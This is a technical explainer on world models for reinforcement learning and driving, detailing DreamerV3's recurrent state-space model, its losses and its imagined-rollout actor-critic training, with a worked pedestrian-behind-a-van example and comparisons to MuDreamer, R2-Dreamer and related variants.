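# World models for decision making: latent dynamics in DreamerV3 and MuZero, and generative video models in driving

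## What a world model is and how it can serve a decision

A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations, states or rewards from the past and from actions. It is usually a neural network trained on records of what an agent saw, what it did and what happened next. Researchers build world models for game-playing programs, robots and self-driving cars so that these systems can estimate the results of an action before taking it.

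The predictions take different forms. DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system, predicts compact internal states and trains on them. MuZero, which plays board games and video games, predicts rewards and values and searches over them. Recent driving models generate video of traffic. Every such model makes mistakes, many of them harmless, so it matters which predictions a decision depends on.

### A car, a parked van and a pedestrian

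Suppose a car is driving towards a parked van, and a pedestrian may be standing behind the van. The *agent* is the program that drives the car. Every second, it receives an *observation* (camera images and the car's speed) and chooses an *action* (steering, accelerator, brake). It also receives a *reward*, a number its designers use to score how well things are going. In this example, the reward is 1 for each second at normal speed, 0.5 for each second at a crawl, and −500 for hitting someone. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it knows.

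Keeping speed always earns more in the next second, so a policy that looked only at the next reward would never brake for the van. What it needs is the *value* of a situation: the discounted sum of future rewards expected from a state $s$ under a given policy $\pi$,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right].$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, passing the van safely requires two slow seconds, and any collision would come in the third. The discounted penalty is then 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 for slowing down and 0.9² × 500 = 405 for a collision. If a slow car can always stop in time and a fast one never can, slowing down is the better choice whenever the chance of a pedestrian stepping out is above 0.95/405, about 1 in 430.

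The decision therefore depends on one probability, not on details such as the van's colour. If the model estimates that probability as 1 in 2,000 when it is really 1 in 100, the car will drive past at full speed.

A real collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 was close to this example. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a driverless Waymo car had been travelling at 17 mph near a school before it struck a nine-year-old who had crossed between two cars in a queue. The child had minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked to under 6 mph before contact, whereas the company's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison starts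 when the child comes into view. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened its investigation, the road-safety regulator NHTSA asks whether the car was appropriately cautious in the seconds before that, given the school, the hour and the children nearby. In the terms above, this is a question about the value of slowing down for a pedestrian whom no camera has yet detected.

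### What the car cannot see

This difficulty is called *partial observability*. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes it with two probability distributions. The first, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, gives the true state of the world from the previous state and action. The second, $p(o_t \mid s_t)$, gives the observation from the state. The pedestrian is part of $s_t$ but may have no effect on $o_t$, and the agent has access only to its history of observations and actions.

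Suppose a child walked behind the van two seconds ago. The current image may be identical to one from a street with no child, and a policy that uses only the current image has to treat the two streets alike. Many world models therefore maintain a *latent state*, a compact vector that represents the current situation. At every step, the network updates it from the previous latent state, the last action and the new observation. Ideally, it keeps any past information that helps predict the future, such as the child's disappearance or the speed of an oncoming car, which a single image does not show.

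In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tested how much such a memory helped in a simple car-racing game. They trained one network to compress each frame into 32 numbers, and a second, recurrent network to predict the next 32 from the past and the steering. A controller with at most 867 parameters then drove the car. When it received only the compressed current frame, the car wobbled, missed sharp corners and averaged 632 points. When it also received the recurrent network's internal state, which served as the memory, the average rose to 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. Some of that gain might have come from the controller being larger, since adding a layer to the version without memory raised its average to 788, though this was still well below 906.

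### Imitation, trial and error, and learned models

Driving researchers most often train a policy to imitate human drivers. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form, behaviour cloning. Researchers collect $N$ pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that a human driver took in it, then adjust the policy $\pi$ to make the average mismatch between its actions and the drivers' actions, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(\pi(s_i), a_i)$, small. This requires no reward or world model, but it gives the policy no information about actions the drivers did not take. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual failure, in which a small error takes the car into a situation that is rare in the recordings, where the policy makes a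 larger error, and so on until the car leaves its route or hits something. A further problem is that careless and careful drivers both appear to have done well when passing parked vans, because in nearly all recordings nobody steps out into the road.

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to improve a policy. *Model-free* reinforcement learning uses only rewards the agent has received, trying actions and making the successful ones more likely. It can surpass the drivers in the recordings, but it has to collide to learn that collisions are bad, so it can't be trained on a public road. *Model-based* reinforcement learning first learns how states follow from actions, then uses those predictions to improve or choose actions. Its main advantage is that it needs less real experience. PlaNet, built by Hafner and colleagues, learned simulated control tasks such as balancing and walking from images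 with on average 200 times less interaction than the model-free systems they compared it with, for similar computing time. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, adds that a model of how the world behaves remains usable when the task, and with it the reward, changes. However, learning a model introduces a new source of error, because the policy may perform well only in the model.

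These categories mix freely in practice. A driving policy may start from imitation and continue with reinforcement learning inside a learned model.

### From Dyna to PlaNet

The idea is older than deep learning. Richard Sutton introduced a system called Dyna in 1990 and summarized it a year later in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*. The system learned a model of the effects of its actions and practised on that model between real steps. In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested it in a maze of 6 by 9 squares. With 100 imagined steps for each real one, Dyna generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip, far sooner than trial and error alone. When Sutton later opened a shortcut in another maze, only a version with a bonus for actions it had not tried recently found it. Dyna's models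 were tables, and the agent always knew where it was. In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (2016), Finn and Levine replaced the table with a network that predicted video and used it to control a real robot arm. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a video game. PlaNet followed that year. It planned in a latent space learned from images and led to the Dreamer systems.

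### Four uses of a world model

*Imagination training* comes closest to Dyna. The model produces rollouts, sequences of steps in which it takes its own predictions as input, and reinforcement learning improves the policy on these instead of on real experience. DreamerV3 works this way. The finished policy can act without any search. The model must predict the reward and the next state correctly wherever the policy goes as it improves, which may be far from anything in the training data. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well in the model, including behaviour that scores well only because of the model's mistakes. The result is *model exploitation*, in which the policy scores well in the model but fails in reality.

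Ha and Schmidhuber ran into this in a second game, in which the player dodges fireballs for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. They trained the model on 10,000 episodes of random play. In some early runs, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting in the model but didn't work in the real game. They then varied the model's "temperature", the amount of randomness in its predictions, and trained a new controller at each setting.

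| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Controllers with near-perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful, since they did no better in the real game than random play, which survived 210 steps. At the lowest temperature, the model's monsters never fired. Raising the temperature made the model more random and removed this loophole, but too much randomness made the task too hard to learn. Scores inside the model did not show which temperature was best, so finding it required tests in the real game. For a car, the equivalent is a test in the real world, which engineers most want to avoid.

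A second use of a world model is to search for an action at the moment of decision. PlaNet has no policy network. At each step it samples many sequences of actions, predicts the rewards along each, keeps the best, and samples new sequences near those. After several rounds it carries out the first action of the result, observes again, and repeats the search. MuZero searches a tree of possible moves. For this use, the model has to rank the best first action highest. Errors late in a rollout matter less, because the agent will plan again before it gets there. Overestimates matter a good deal, because the highest-scoring of thousands of candidates may well be the one whose reward the model most overestimates. PlaNet learns to reconstruct camera frames because this gives the network a rich training signal, but while planning it predicts reward from the latent state and generates no images.

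The third use is to propose or rank whole trajectories by their predicted futures. A driving system might take several candidate paths past the van, predict what follows from each, and score the outcomes. This differs from search only in degree, and Finn and Levine's robot falls between the two. Their network learned from 50,000 pushes by ten robot arms to predict the next camera frames from the arm's commands. A user marked a point on an object and a place where it should go. The robot then predicted about 800 milliseconds ahead and chose the push most likely to move the point there. With objects the network had never seen, the marked point ended an average of 2.5 pixels from its goal, compared with 3.2 for the best simple rule and 5.1 at the start. The gain was modest, and the images were low-resolution, at 64 by 64 pixels. Some failures came from wrong predictions, as when an empty bottle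 slid along with the arm instead of turning. Others happened when the arm covered the object, and the system tracked a point on the arm and moved that to the goal instead.

To rank actions, a world model must correctly predict how their outcomes differ. If a driving model always predicts that a pedestrian will stop at the kerb, whatever the car does, then braking and not braking appear equally safe, and the model can't help choose between them, however realistic its video is.

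A world model can also generate training data or tests for events that a company may have rarely recorded, such as a child stepping out from behind a van at dusk in the rain. For training, the event must be physically possible, and the images must affect the driving network as real ones would. Testing is more demanding because the outcome must match what would happen on the road. The car must stop for the generated child if, and only if, it would have stopped for a real one. This requires other road users that respond to the car and a reliable way to tell whether a collision occurred. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, reviewed 163 papers that built world models and found only 6 with an interface for querying the state of objects or physical parameters while the model runs. With many of the others, a tester would have to judge from the images whether the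 car hit anything.

### One name for many systems

The term "world model" is now used loosely. The survey *World Models* (2026), which shares its title with Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, lists models for reinforcement learning, video generators that model neither actions nor rewards, language models, and simulators for medicine and climate science. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) proposes a formal definition that covers only models of the physical world, which on a strict reading excludes a model of chess. Because of this confusion, two papers can both report strong progress and still not be comparable. As *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out, a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its frames look, and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task.

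Two components recur in the video generators. A *tokeniser* is a network that compresses video frames into a smaller representation. The generator works on this representation, and a matching decoder turns its output back into pictures. Ha and Schmidhuber used an early version of the same idea, compressing each frame to only 32 numbers. A *diffusion model* generates an image or video by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in steps. It learns to do this by training on real examples with noise mixed in. Earlier frames and the car's actions can guide what it generates.

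Researchers test driving policies in open loop or closed loop. An *open-loop* test compares the policy's output with a recording, and the output doesn't affect what comes next. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's actions change what it sees next, so its errors can accumulate and it has to recover from them. Guan and colleagues note that open-loop comparison takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but often fails to measure collision avoidance or recovery. If the recorded driver passed the van at full speed and nobody stepped out, open-loop scoring treats slowing down as an error.

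## How DreamerV3 learns to predict in a latent space

DreamerV3 consists of a world model, a policy (the *actor*) and a network that estimates values (the *critic*). Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues train all three at once on stored experience (*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, 2025). The actor chooses actions based on the world model's latent state, not the camera image, so it cannot react to anything the latent state leaves out.

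DreamerV3's world model is a *recurrent state-space model* (RSSM), a design inherited from PlaNet. Its latent state has a deterministic part, $h_t$, and a random part, $z_t$. The deterministic part is a long vector, computed from earlier states and actions, that serves as the memory. The random part is a set of variables that each take one of a fixed number of values. According to the preprint of the same work, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the default model has 200 million parameters, with 8,192 numbers in $h_t$ and 64 possible values for each variable in $z_t$.

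### One time step

Suppose the car's camera has just recorded a child walking behind the parked van. Before the next image arrives, the *sequence model*, a recurrent network, computes $h_t$ from the previous latent state and the last action. The *dynamics predictor* uses only $h_t$ to assign probabilities to the possible values of $z_t$, in effect predicting what the camera will show. Once the actual image, $x_t$, arrives, the *encoder* computes $z_t$ from $h_t$ and $x_t$. Three further networks, called heads, use the whole latent state, $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$, to predict the reward $r_t$, whether the episode continues ($c_t$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it has ended), and the image.

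| Part | Equation | Runs without an observation? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | $h_t = f_\phi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | Yes |
| Encoder | $z_t \sim q_\phi(z \mid h_t, x_t)$ | No |
| Dynamics predictor | $\hat{z}_t \sim p_\phi(z \mid h_t)$ | Yes |
| Reward predictor | $\hat{r}_t \sim p_\phi(r \mid s_t)$ | Yes |
| Continue predictor | $\hat{c}_t \sim p_\phi(c \mid s_t)$ | Yes |
| Decoder | $\hat{x}_t \sim p_\phi(x \mid s_t)$ | It can, but the policy doesn't need it |

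The symbol $\phi$ stands for the parameters of all six networks, and $\sim$ means that the value on the left is a random draw from the distribution on the right.

A rollout has no new images, so the encoder cannot run. The model draws $\hat{z}_t$ from the dynamics predictor, uses it in place of $z_t$, and passes it back to the sequence model together with the actor's next action. The decoder is useful here only for showing people what the model predicts. Hafner and colleagues used it this way for a maze and a four-legged robot. They gave the model five images and the full list of actions, and decoded its predictions for the next 45 frames.

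Because $\hat{z}_t$ is a random draw, each rollout shows only one possible future. The child comes out in some rollouts and stays hidden in others. Any comparison of a rollout with a recording has to allow for this, so *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) runs DreamerV3 500 times from the same starting state and averages the predicted latent vectors.

### The three losses

The world model learns from batches of 16 stored sequences, each 64 steps long. Training adjusts all its networks together to minimise

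$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\right)\right],$$

where

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\ln\left[p_\phi(x_t \mid s_t)\, p_\phi(r_t \mid s_t)\, p_\phi(c_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\left(1, \mathrm{KL}\left[\mathrm{sg}(q_t) \,\|\, p_t\right]\right),$$

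$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \max\left(1, \mathrm{KL}\left[q_t \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\right]\right).$$

The *prediction loss* is large when the heads assign a low probability to the image, reward or continuation that occurred. Minimizing it trains the model to keep enough information in the latent state to reproduce all three.

The other two losses compare the encoder's distribution for the random part of the state, $q_t$, with the dynamics predictor's, $p_t$. They use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_k q(k) \ln(q(k)/p(k))$, which is zero when the two distributions match. In effect, it measures how unexpected the image was, given the model's prediction. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If the encoder gives a value a probability of 1 and the predictor gave it 0.5, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the predictor gave it 0.01, the divergence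 is 4.6 nats.

The *dynamics loss* and the *representation loss* always have the same numerical value, but they change different networks. Each uses the *stop-gradient* operator, sg, which makes training treat the term inside it as a constant. As a result, the dynamics loss moves the prediction towards the encoder's output, and the representation loss moves the encoder's output towards the prediction. The representation loss could lead the encoder to ignore the image and always produce the same $z_t$, which would be perfectly predictable but contain no information about the image. To reduce this risk, DreamerV3 gives the representation loss a weight of only 0.1, so the predictor adapts more than the encoder.

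A small weight on the representation loss, which trains the encoder to make $z_t$ easier to predict, still helps. The dynamics predictor samples each variable in $z_t$ independently given $h_t$, which is fast but works only if the encoder produces variables that are easy to predict one at a time. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) tested several weights in a variant of DreamerV3 that learns without reconstruction. Without the representation loss, the other losses spiked suddenly. With a weight of 0.2, details such as the floor and the robot's shadow sometimes vanished from the latent state. Average scores on 20 simulated control tasks were 714 without the loss, 785 with a weight of 0.05, and 604 with a weight of 0.2.

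The $\max(1, \cdot)$ in both formulas is called *free bits*. When the divergence is below 1 nat, the loss is constant and has no effect on training. A fifty-fifty surprise of 0.69 nats therefore doesn't push the encoder to leave that information out of the latent state. This is a second protection against an empty latent state. Hafner and colleagues also credit free bits, combined with the small representation weight, with removing the need to adjust the weight for different kinds of environment. Earlier systems needed strong pressure towards simple representations for detailed 3D scenes, but weak pressure for games in which single pixels matter.

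The last safeguard keeps probabilities above zero. If the predictor gives zero probability to a value that then occurs, the divergence is infinite, and Hafner and colleagues had seen sudden jumps in the divergence in earlier experiments. They therefore mix 99% of the output of both the encoder and the dynamics predictor with 1% of a uniform distribution. With 64 possible values, each value has a probability of at least 0.01/64, or 1 in 6,400, so a single variable can add at most ln 6,400, about 8.8 nats, to the divergence.

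### Rewards of very different sizes

Hafner and colleagues use the same settings for more than 150 tasks, and a success may be worth 1 point in one game and 1,000 in another. With an ordinary squared error, a network that predicts 0 in both games receives a correction 1,000 times larger in the second, which can make training diverge. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with a function called *symlog*, and converts predictions back with its inverse, *symexp*:

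$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1), \qquad \mathrm{symexp}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\left(e^{|x|}-1\right).$$

Symlog turns a reward of 1,000 into ln 1,001, about 6.9, and a reward of 1 into ln 2, about 0.69, so the corrections they produce now differ by a factor of about ten. Unlike a plain logarithm, symlog accepts zero and negative numbers, and it leaves numbers close to zero almost unchanged.

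DreamerV3 applies symlog to observations that come as lists of numbers, such as a robot's joint positions. Symlog alone is not enough for rewards and values, because they are often uncertain. Suppose driving past the van gives a reward of −500 once in 100 times and 0 otherwise, an average of −5. A network that minimises the squared error on symlog values would learn the average of the compressed numbers, 0.01 × −6.2 = −0.062. This converts back to −0.064, which understates the average penalty by a factor of almost 80.

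For this reason, the reward predictor and the critic give probabilities for a fixed set of numbers, called bins, which run from symexp(−20) to symexp(20), or about ±485 million. The bins are close together near zero and far apart at the extremes. The prediction is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities. (One passage of the paper assigns the simpler symlog error to the reward predictor, but its methods section gives the version with bins.)

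To train such a network, the true number $y$ must also become a set of probabilities. The *two-hot* encoding divides the weight between the two bins on either side of it, $b_k$ and $b_{k+1}$:

$$w_k = \frac{b_{k+1}-y}{b_{k+1}-b_k}, \qquad w_{k+1} = \frac{y-b_k}{b_{k+1}-b_k}.$$

If the bins were at the symexp of each whole number from −20 to 20, a reward of 1,000 would fall between symexp(6) = 402 and symexp(7) = 1,096. The upper bin would get a weight of 0.86 and the lower one 0.14, so that their weighted average is 1,000. The loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_i w_i \ln p_i$, where $w_i$ is the weight of bin $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability the network gave it. The bins' values do not appear in this formula, so large rewards no longer cause large corrections. In the example of the van, the network can learn to put 99% of the probability at 0 and 1% around −500, which gives the correct average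 of −5.

Hafner and colleagues removed these techniques one at a time on 14 varied tasks. Each helped on average, though often on only some of the tasks. The unequal weights and free bits in the KL loss mattered most, followed by the two-hot loss and a method for scaling returns in the actor's training.

### Does the model need to reconstruct images?

The policy never uses the decoder, so the decoder is trained only for its effect on the latent state. Hafner and colleagues measured that effect on the same 14 tasks by blocking either the reconstruction gradients or the reward and value gradients from changing the latent state. Performance depended mainly on the reconstruction gradients, though the reward and value gradients improved it further on some tasks. This reliance on reconstruction distinguishes DreamerV3 from MuZero, which learns without reconstructing images.

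The likely reason, as with PlaNet, is that images are a richer training signal than rewards. In the version of Minecraft used to test DreamerV3, an episode lasts up to 36,000 steps and offers 12 main rewards. Each step also supplies an image of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels, or 12,288 numbers to predict.

One objection to reconstructing images is that most pixel values are irrelevant to the task. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) argues that large areas such as the background dominate the reconstruction error, so the network uses its capacity on them and may miss small objects that decide the task. A pedestrian 4 pixels wide and 8 pixels high covers less than 1% of a 64 × 64 image. A decoder that drew the road, the van and the sky well but left out the pedestrian would still have a low loss.

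Burchi and Timofte's MuDreamer tests this. Its decoder is only for display and cannot influence the latent state. Instead, the world model predicts the value of each state and, from each new image, the action the agent just took. On 20 control tasks with plain backgrounds, Burchi and Timofte report an average score of 785, against 740 for DreamerV3. In a revised preprint, Hafner and colleagues later published DreamerV3 scores for the same tasks that average 786.

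The difference is much larger with distracting backgrounds. When Burchi and Timofte replaced the backgrounds with real videos of cars driving, which were irrelevant to the task, MuDreamer averaged 517 and DreamerV3 only 84, not far above the 48 for random actions. On a task where the agent must swing a small ball into a cup, MuDreamer scored 905 and DreamerV3 scored 28. Images decoded from DreamerV3's latent states showed details of the background but not the robot's body, while MuDreamer's showed the body against a blurred background. MuDreamer was not reliable either, since it scored zero on one of the tasks with rare rewards.

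More generally, this approach is weak when rewards are rare. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) compared several versions in Crafter, a simplified form of Minecraft whose score favours discovering new achievements. The paper's own variant predicts the *embedding* of the next image, the vector that the encoder's first layers compute from it, instead of its pixels.

| Version | Crafter score |
|---|---|
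| Dreamer-CDP (predicts the next embedding) | 16.2% |
| DreamerV3 (reconstructs the image) | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP without reward gradients | 12.7% |
| MuDreamer (predicts value and last action) | 7.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP without dynamics and representation losses | 6.3% |
| Neither reconstruction nor embedding prediction | 3.2% |

The difference between the first two rows is within the noise, and DreamerV3 collected more total reward (11.7 against 9.8). In the bottom row, where the model learned only from rewards, continuation and the KL losses, it was nearly useless. The latent state seems to need a rich signal at every step, but the signal doesn't have to be pixels. Rewards alone would be a particularly poor signal for a car, because if no recorded drive contains a collision, no reward depends on the pedestrian.

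Predicting embeddings has a danger of its own, called *collapse*. If the encoder gives every image the same embedding, the prediction is always right and worthless. Hauri and Zenke avoid this with a stop-gradient on the target and a higher learning rate for the predictor. Morihira and colleagues use a loss called Barlow Twins. It computes the correlation $C_{ij}$ between the $i$-th number derived from the latent state and the $j$-th number of the image's embedding, over a whole batch, and minimises

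$$\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2.$$

The first term requires matching numbers to rise and fall together, which rules out constant numbers. The second penalizes overlap in the information that different numbers carry. Without a decoder, a training run took 4.4 hours instead of 7.0. Morihira and colleagues' method scored similarly to DreamerV3 on standard control tasks and clearly better on five tasks where they had shrunk the important objects, for example reducing a target to one third of its usual size. They have not yet tested it with moving backgrounds.

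R2-Dreamer matches the latent state to the embedding of the current image. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) introduces NE-Dreamer, which instead uses a transformer to predict the next image's embedding from the history of latent states and actions. NE-Dreamer clearly beat both DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer on four tasks that require an agent to remember what it saw in a 3D maze. Almost all of the gain disappeared when Bredis and colleagues switched the target back to the current image. After training, they also fitted decoders to the latent states to see what these contained. In DreamerV3, the object relevant to the task was sometimes present at one step and gone soon after, although the scene had not changed. The same failure could make a car lose track of a child behind a van. All the models compared had 12 million parameters,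 so it remains unclear whether DreamerV3 loses objects as easily at its default size.

Removing the decoder does not by itself make a model robust to new surroundings. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung et al., 2026) trained agents on clean images, then tested them with changes to the background, lighting or camera position. On six control tasks, DreamerV3 scored an average of 635, and TD-MPC2, which plans in a latent space without a decoder, averaged 599. An unfamiliar image produces an unfamiliar latent state, and the error can grow at each step of a rollout, whether or not the model has a decoder. VIGOR also trains the model to predict the same future latent states from heavily altered images as it would from lightly altered ones. This raised TD-MPC2's average to 778, and the paper reports that it improved DreamerV3 as well.

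World models can learn through reconstruction or embedding prediction without a task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) trains DreamerV3, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer world models with no gradients from task rewards. A separate reward predictor and policy then learn from the trained models' latent states. MuDreamer could not learn this way in its present form because its value target depends on the reward.

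### Keeping several futures apart

Using dice-like variables for $z_t$ also affects what the model can predict. The first Dreamer used a Gaussian, which has a single peak at its mean. If the child may come out on the left or the right of the van, that peak falls between the two, where the child will never be. DreamerV2 replaced the Gaussian with discrete variables, and DreamerV3 kept them. These can give "left" and "right" half the probability each, so every rollout follows one or the other.

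*Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (Wong, 2026) returns to Gaussian latents, which have smoother gradients than DreamerV3's discrete ones. Its method, ProbDreamer, follows several hypotheses at once by keeping a set of *particles*, each a complete latent state with its own rollout. Wong tested it in a simple game of tag in which three pursuers switch at random between chasing the agent and cutting it off. With two particles, the average score was −8.79, compared with −9.21 for a Dreamer with a single Gaussian rollout (0 is perfect). This is weak evidence for changing DreamerV3, because the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs and the comparison does not include DreamerV3's discrete latents.

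The more ambitious versions failed badly. When Wong let each of two particles branch into four possible actions and kept the branches that looked most promising, the score fell to −53.78. Wong suspects the cause is the critic, which gives some unrealistic futures very high values early in training. The selection step is then more likely to keep those futures, and a rollout has no observations to correct the error.

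## How DreamerV3 trains a policy on imagined trajectories

DreamerV3 trains its actor and critic on imagined trajectories, which are rollouts of its world model. The agent acts in the real environment mainly to collect data, which it stores in a replay buffer.

To choose a real action, the agent samples from the actor's action probabilities for the current latent state, without running the model forward. Hafner and colleagues call this acting "without lookahead". A car controlled this way would slow down for the parked van only if earlier rollouts had trained the actor to do so.

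### One update

Suppose the replay buffer contains the moment just after a child walked behind the van. The encoder computes the latent state $s_1$ for that moment. The actor samples an action, such as braking, and the world model predicts the next latent state, $s_2$. These two steps repeat until the rollout contains 16 states. (The preprint lists the horizon as 15, which agrees if the starting state is not counted.) For each state, the model also predicts a reward and whether the episode continues, and the critic estimates its value.

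The first Dreamer started an imagined rollout from every replayed state in a batch. If DreamerV3 does the same with its 16 sequences of 64 steps, each update uses 1,024 rollouts, or about 15,000 imagined steps. On Atari games, the agent makes 32 real decisions between updates, so it would train on roughly 480 imagined steps for each real one. Each rollout is short and starts from a situation that really occurred, which limits how far the model's errors can build up.

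### The λ-return

DreamerV3's discount factor is 0.997, so rewards hundreds of steps away still matter, but a short rollout doesn't reach them. If the reward were the same at every step, the first 15 steps would supply only about 4% of the discounted total. In Minecraft, where the agent acts 20 times a second, 15 steps last less than a second. The critic has to account for all the rewards after the rollout ends.

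The *λ-return* combines the predicted rewards with the critic's values:

$$R_t^\lambda = r_t + \gamma c_t\left[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\right], \qquad R_T^\lambda = v_T.$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, $v_{t+1}$ is the critic's value for the next state, and $T$ is the last state of the rollout. The parameter $\lambda$, which DreamerV3 sets to 0.95, controls how much the estimate relies on the rest of the rollout instead of on $v_{t+1}$.

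Both the *Nature* article and the preprint have $v_t$ where this formula has $v_{t+1}$. This appears to be a slip, because with $\lambda = 0$ the printed version would estimate a state's value from that same value and ignore the state that the action led to. *DiffDreamer* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which extends Dreamer to drones, gives the usual form with $t+1$.

Here is a three-step example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ as in the earlier calculation for the van. The car crawls for two seconds, earning 0.5 each time, then passes the van at normal speed and earns 1. Suppose the critic values the four states at 6, 7, 8 and 10. (A reward of 1 every second forever is worth exactly 10 at this discount.) The calculation runs backwards from the end:

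$$R_4^\lambda = 10$$

$$R_3^\lambda = 1 + 0.9\,(0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 10) = 10$$

$$R_2^\lambda = 0.5 + 0.9\,(0.05 \times 8 + 0.95 \times 10) = 9.41$$

$$R_1^\lambda = 0.5 + 0.9\,(0.05 \times 7 + 0.95 \times 9.41) = 8.86$$

The critic had valued the first state at 6, so the *advantage*, the return minus the critic's estimate, is 2.86. With $\lambda = 0$, the return would have been 0.5 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.8, which uses one predicted reward and the critic's value for the next state. With $\lambda = 1$, it would have been 9.05, which uses all three predicted rewards and only the critic's last value.

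Suppose the car keeps its speed and the child steps out. The rewards are 1, 1 and −500, and the episode ends, so $c_3 = 0$ and $R_3^\lambda = -500$. If the critic gives the first three states the same values as before, $R_1^\lambda$ is about −363. But this return appears only if the dynamics predictor sometimes produces a future in which the child steps out.

### Updating the critic

The critic learns to predict the λ-returns. It gives a probability distribution over the same widely spaced bins as the reward predictor, and training minimises

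$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\psi(R_t^\lambda \mid s_t),$$

where $\psi$ stands for the critic's parameters.

The critic's targets depend partly on its own predictions, so its errors can compound. To slow this, Hafner and colleagues also train the critic to keep its predictions close to those of an older, averaged copy of itself. They initialize the last layer of both the critic and the reward predictor to zero, because random initial weights can produce large predicted rewards that delay learning.

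The critic also learns from rewards the agent actually received, through a second loss with a weight of 0.3 that uses λ-returns computed along replayed sequences. This helps in environments where the reward is hard to predict. The actor has no equivalent loss and learns only from imagined steps.

### Updating the actor

The actor's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{R_t^\lambda - v_t}{\max(1, S)}\right)\ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\, \mathrm{H}\!\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\right]\right],$$

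where $\theta$ stands for the actor's parameters. The first term makes an action more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. The stop-gradient, sg, means that the advantage acts as a fixed weight, so no gradient passes back through the world model. This method, called Reinforce, works for both button presses and continuous steering.

The second term is a bonus for *entropy*, H, which is high when the actor spreads its probability over many actions. This bonus keeps the agent trying alternatives. The paper's formula leaves the term's sign unclear, but PyTorch's *DreamerV3ActorLoss* subtracts it from the loss, according to its documentation, so higher entropy lowers the loss.

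The weight of the bonus, $\eta$, is 0.0003 for every task. A fixed weight would normally cause trouble, since an advantage might be 0.1 in one game and 1,000 in another. DreamerV3 therefore divides advantages by $S$, the range of the returns:

$$S = \mathrm{EMA}\left(\mathrm{Per}(R_t^\lambda, 95) - \mathrm{Per}(R_t^\lambda, 5),\ 0.99\right).$$

Per gives the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch, and EMA is a moving average that smooths the result over many updates.

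In a game with frequent rewards and returns between 0 and 2,000, $S$ is somewhat below 2,000, and the scaled returns differ by about 1. In a game where the agent has not yet found any reward, all returns are close to zero and differ mainly because of the critic's errors. $S$ is then below 1, so the returns are divided by the floor of 1 instead, which avoids amplifying these errors. With 25 possible actions, the entropy bonus is worth at most 0.0003 × ln 25, or about 0.001, which is enough to keep the agent's choices varied while it has no other reason to prefer one action. Once the agent finds a reward of 1, the advantage is much larger than the bonus, and the actor begins to favour the actions that led to the reward.

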